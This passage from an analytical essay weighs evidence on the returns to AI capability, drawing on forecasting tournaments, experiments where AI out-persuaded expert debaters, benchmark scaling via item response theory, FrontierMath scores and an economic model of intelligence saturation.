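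The scores also don't show where the ceiling is. An average of 0.083 would be the best possible if every event had a true chance of about 9% or 91%. If better information could make most outcomes nearly certain, there would be much more room for improvement.

### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared humans and AI on the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems in four consecutive quarters. The table shows the AI team's score relative to the professionals, where a negative score means the AI team did worse.

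| Quarter | AI team's relative score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

In February 2026, professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI. Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its wider community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

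On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants took part. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre development.

The rankings don't show how far ahead the AI was or whether it would win again with different questions. With hundreds of entrants, the winner probably had some luck. Three AI systems in the top five are harder to explain by luck alone, unless a large share of the entrants were AI systems.

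*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described such tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Cup is still some evidence against the first prediction, but its results rank entrants separately, and the prediction was made most confidently about teams of trained people with tools. Good Judgment reported in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it had invited the leading AI laboratories to a live contest against its superforecasters, but none had accepted.

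The way AI systems work casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that speed would rarely matter. The Preseen collaborator considers speed AI's main advantage in forecasting. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take this forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A human team could use AI for the same research, so whether the prediction holds depends partly on whether an AI research assistant counts as a "simple automated tool".

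### How much better forecasts could become

Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting has little room left for improvement. He co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets made errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football results, and 6% smaller for cinema takings. If large markets barely improve on a simple model, perhaps most of the remaining error is chance.

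Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He points out that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, for instance by limiting team spending on players. In the football data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions, so the limit from football doesn't apply there.

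Reeves and his co-authors had considered a similar objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, which should be easier to predict. The best market's typical error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small. This result answers the objection better for football than for geopolitics.

Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. He gets limits of 56, 65 and 85 by comparison with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. He calculates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, AI forecasters at these levels would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average.

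If those forecasters were well calibrated, the average Brier score on such questions would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23 at the lowest limit and 0.19 at the highest. Even in the optimistic case, most of the uncertainty would remain. Alexander acknowledges that the calculations are rough. They also assume that future gains will resemble earlier ones, which is what he and Reeves disagree about.

Neither ForecastBench nor the Cup provides enough evidence yet to decide between them. If AI systems of different designs stopped improving near the superforecasters' level over the next few rounds, that would support Reeves. The systems still have obvious faults. Telling the Future reports that some can't read certain web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident. Correcting these faults might bring the systems closer to the ceiling, but the faults don't show where the ceiling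 is.

These tests are also weak evidence about strategy, because a planner has to predict what would happen after each possible decision, not just what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the essay appeared. It also reports that experts thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

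Forecasts over the periods that concern Barak and Edelman also take years to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, but nobody can score that forecast for years, and one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was right.

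### Experiments on persuasion

In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns to model size in AI persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), they found larger effects from post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text, and from the instructions given to the model. The diminishing returns found in 2024 were therefore specific to model size and didn't show that AI was near a ceiling in persuasion.

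Neither result shows whether AI can persuade better than a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and compared the changes in ratings with those after a neutral chat about something else. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

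All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
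| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |

In the coaching experiment, returning debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in that experiment. On the same basis, the AI led uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.

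AI's lead was larger among people who initially opposed a policy than among those who already agreed with it. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agree have less room to move, since the scale stops at 100.

### Speed and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

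The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the returns to each extra claim diminished. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. If the pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in total, and each additional claim would add roughly 0.05 points. People might stop reading before then.

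This is a correlation between groups. The restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims of the replies, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human replies but may have slowed people who would normally use prepared answers.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence would bring much power to manipulate people. They compared manipulating people to talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The experiments contradict any claim that champion debaters are at the limit of persuasion by text. But they give little evidence that AI's lead came from better reasoning, since the lead vanished when the AI wrote as slowly and briefly as a person.

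Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 responded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The results apply to conversations between strangers who had volunteered for online studies. Friends, negotiators or people speaking face to face might do better against AI.

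### Acting against one's own interest

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. After a conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

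Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised this kind of evidence. They objected to an earlier test, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Giving £1 is an even smaller sacrifice, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest either, so none of the four experiments tests their prediction as worded.

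The experiments do weaken their reason for it. If chance had left trained persuaders with almost no room to improve, the AI could not have tripled the canvassers' effect on donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow typing is a minor human weakness, like the limited patience they mentioned, or that people resist harmful requests much more strongly than requests to help a charity.

For a direct test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something clearly bad for them, such as handing their savings to a fraudster, and no ethics committee would approve it. Records of real scams could provide some evidence, but the victims were not randomly assigned to a human or an AI.

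## From one bounded task to many

In the forum discussion about existing scientific data, the sceptic also gave a programming example. An AI asked to make a program run faster might use the computing power available to produce code 10% faster than the best human version. With infinite computing power but no new information, it might manage 11%. The sceptic made up these figures and said that 1,000% and 1,010% would make the same point, that the task leaves almost nothing more to gain.

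The sceptic's opponent agreed that there is a limit to how fast a program can run. Even a being as far above humans as humans are above insects might not be able to improve a sorting program much. But the opponent said this was like a god being unable to make two plus two equal three, which doesn't limit what the god could do elsewhere. The opponent also thought that an AI only slightly better than people at politics and engineering could be extremely dangerous.

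The opponent is right that a limit on one task isn't a limit on all tasks, but gives no evidence that a more intelligent system would find many other valuable tasks to do. The sceptic's example is a program that people have already made fast, so it has no bearing on tasks that nobody can do yet. The total return to intelligence depends heavily on how many such tasks there are.

### Adding up tasks

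A hypothetical endless list of tasks has ten at each difficulty level, starting from level 1. A system's chance of completing a task follows a logistic curve. The chance is 50% at the system's own level, 73% one level below and 27% one level above.

As the system becomes more capable, its chance of completing any particular task levels off near 100%. But one more unit of capability gives it the same chance at level 6 that it used to have at level 5, the same at level 7 that it used to have at level 6, and so on. Its success rates all shift up one level, so it completes about ten more tasks on average.

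The table compares this list with two others. In the thinning list, level 1 has 320 tasks and the number halves with each later level. In the thickening list, level 1 has one task and the number doubles with each later level.

| Rise in capability | Gain in the chance of completing one level-5 task | Extra tasks completed, ten per level | Extra tasks completed, thinning list | Extra tasks completed, thickening list |
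|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 | 23 points | 10 | 28 | 61 |
| From 6 to 7 | 15 points | 10 | 15 | 122 |
| From 7 to 8 | 7 points | 10 | 8 | 245 |

The curve for each task is the same in all three lists, but the total return is steady in one, falls in another and rises in the third. The gain from a little more capability depends on how many tasks lie near the system's level, where success is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. If some tasks are worth more than others, the gain depends on the combined value of the tasks near that level.

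The argument from a maximum still applies if the list of tasks ends. If the list with ten tasks per level stops at level 100, no system can complete more than 1,000 tasks, so the gains must eventually shrink. But each extra unit of capability still adds close to ten completed tasks over almost the whole range, and the gain falls to five only when capability rises from 100 to 101. We therefore learn very little about the next few gains from knowing that the list ends somewhere.

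Nobody knows how valuable tasks are spread over levels of difficulty. One forum contributor guessed that the spread is wide and fairly smooth, but thought the value of the harder tasks was very difficult to estimate. People have already done many of the obvious tasks within their reach, so the first system to reach a new level might find easy gains there. The contributor expected those gains to shrink once many systems could work at that level.

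The contributor also pointed out that a problem's difficulty can change. A theorem almost impossible to prove today may become merely hard after mathematicians prove four others. Repeated attempts also help. A system with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. In practice, the tries may all fail for the same reason, and someone has to be able to recognise a correct solution.

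Gains on different parts of a job can also multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long as necessary on each step, so the project takes four times as long. If ten separate improvements each raise a factory's output by 11%, together they multiply it by 2.8. If each improvement has a limit, the total does too, but it is much higher than the limit on any one improvement.

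### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers have a similar problem when they compare AI models that took different tests. They often use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale.

Suppose a student scores 88% on an easy exam and 50% on a hard one. On the logistic curve used above, the hard exam is two units more difficult. Another student takes only the hard exam and scores 73%, which puts that student one unit above the hard exam's difficulty and three above the easy one's. We can then predict that this student would score 95% on the easy exam.

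*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks and explains its main assumptions. One is that a single underlying ability drives most of a model's answers. Another is that, once a model's ability is known, success on one question doesn't make success on another more likely. The paper describes this second assumption as doubtful for some AI benchmarks.

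Epoch AI uses a version of the theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. According to its *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, with a slope for each benchmark that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

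Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the early data are very uncertain. Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

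A steady rise of this kind is enough to saturate a typical benchmark quickly. At 14 points a year, a model's capability rises 28 points in two years. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that raises its score from 5% to 95%, and the next 28 points could add no more than five percentage points. On one with WeirdML's slope, the same rise takes the score only from 5% to 33%. Returns would seem to be diminishing on the first benchmark but not on the second, although capability had risen by the same amount.

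### How FrontierMath filled up

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, shows how fast this can happen. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. It says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The table adds scores from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and its later reports.

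| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Part of the jump from 38% to 88% came from correcting faulty questions, so the scores in the table don't form a single curve. But we can compare gains within each version of the test. If the slope is one, a model that scores *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) units above the test's difficulty. The rise from 13% to 38% is then 1.4 units and the rise from 88% to 97.6% is 1.7, so the later gain of about 10 points represents at least as large a step in capability as the earlier gain of 25.

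That comparison is fragile, however. A model that misses one problem out of 41 scores 97.6%. If GPT-6 Astra had missed two, it would have scored 95.1%, and the last step would have been worth only 1.0 unit. When scores are close to the maximum, a single problem can change the estimate of capability a lot.

The same model can score near the top of one test and near the bottom of another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof-checking program, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model's score therefore depends partly on how hard the designers chose to make the test.

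### What the index can and can't show

The straight line in the index is good evidence that models can keep improving after they reach the top score on a benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the returns to intelligence are steady, because people keep adding harder tests, and Epoch deliberately looks for benchmarks on which models still have room to improve. As long as someone can write a suitable test, researchers can measure progress at each new level, whether or not there is valuable work to do at that level.

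The scale of the index is also a choice. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have picked any other two numbers. It could even have replaced the index with a measure of strength that doubles every five points on the index. Elo ratings and playing strength are related in the same way. If Epoch also converted difficulty this way and adjusted the formula to match, the formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but the best models' strength would grow about sevenfold a year instead of rising in a straight line. We therefore can't tell from the scores which version is right.

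Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index was launched, for example, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

A single number can also hide differences between domains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new questions. An average could therefore keep rising while progress stopped in a domain that few benchmarks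 cover.

### When physical work sets the limit

Adding up completed tasks makes sense only if each one has value on its own. But many tasks contribute to a single product, and improving one helps little if another delays the whole product. As Second Thoughts points out, a crane operator needs skill but can't work faster than the crane, and a worker on an assembly line can't work faster than the line.

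*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, applies this idea to the whole economy. It divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part. Physical inputs such as arms, excavators and classrooms change the world. Intelligence makes those changes more useful but can't replace them, so a restaurant with a perfect recipe still needs a cook.

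They write total output, *Y*, as

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

where *P* is physical input and *I* is intelligence. The weight *τ* sets how important physical input is, and *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − *ρ*). If it is below one, *ρ* is negative, and *I*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows. Output then approaches a limit of *τ*^(1/*ρ*) × *P*. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*.

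The simplest example has *τ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −1, which gives *Y* = 1 / (0.5/*I* + 0.5/*P*). With *P* fixed at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.16, and output stays below 2 however high intelligence goes. The table compares this example with the paper's baseline values of *τ* and *ρ*, and with a case in which intelligence replaces physical input more easily.

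| Intelligence | Output with *τ* = 0.5, elasticity 0.5 | Output with *τ* = 0.2, elasticity 0.6 (baseline) | Output with *τ* = 0.2, elasticity 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Limit | 2 | about 11 | none |

The baseline has a limit too, but that limit is an elevenfold rise in output, which would take an economy growing by 3% a year about 80 years. Someone who accepts the saturation model can therefore still expect AI to transform the economy.

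The figure of 11 isn't a forecast, because Kording and Marinescu didn't estimate the numbers behind it directly. They found no measurement of how easily intelligence replaces physical input, so they used the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing instead. They chose *τ* to illustrate a pattern in which wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks and workers move into physical jobs.

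Some evidence also suggests that returns to intelligence have been modest so far. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak, in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power became far cheaper. In a Danish study, workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Research productivity has fallen even though researchers' computers have improved.

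These findings fit the model but also fit other explanations. Firms may take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and Kording and Marinescu list training costs and institutional inertia as separate obstacles. Falling research productivity may mean that the remaining problems are harder, not that a more capable researcher would gain little. Kording and Marinescu also cite the Swedish study of top earners, which sorted people by wages instead of ability.

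### Could the physical limit move?

The simplest reply is that people can build more physical capital. In the example with a limit of 2, intelligence of 100 gives an output of 1.98. Doubling intelligence would raise output only to about 1.99, but doubling physical input would raise it to 3.92, so investors would have a strong reason to build factories and machines instead of more data centres.

In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have a limit. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. But Smith argues that people can run more AI systems by building data centres, and can build robots for physical work. Each person could then direct many machines, even if none was much cleverer than a human.

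Kording and Marinescu agree that more physical capital would help, but they think it grows far more slowly than AI. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over 30 years, and the decline has been slowing. By contrast, they report that the price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months.

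Those trends might not continue if AI-controlled robots could build more robots. Kording and Marinescu reply that their model would still apply if its two sectors were redefined as work that machines can do and work that only humans can do. Output would still have a limit, but the limit could be much higher. In their model, output can reach at most (1/*s*)^(−1/*ρ*) times its current level, where *s* is the share of income that goes to the sector holding the rest back. With their baseline elasticity, a share of 20% gives a limit of about 11 times current output, and a share of 5% gives about 90 times.

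Intelligence could also make existing physical inputs more productive. Smith suggests that factories could use sensors to record the many small techniques that skilled workers have never written down, and that AI could then quickly test improvements. In the simple example, a better process that doubled each machine's output would raise the limit from 2 to 4 without new machines. Kording and Marinescu hold this productivity fixed in their simulations and leave technological progress in physical production to later research. They would still be right that a given machine has a maximum output, but AI might also design a better machine.

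The third column of results in the table shows that if substitution is easier than they assume, with an elasticity above one, output grows without limit even though physical input stays at 1. Some substitution already happens, as when a video call replaces a business flight or a better design uses less steel. It is harder to see how intelligence could keep replacing steel until a bridge needed almost none, so the elasticity may be high at first and fall as the easy substitutions run out.
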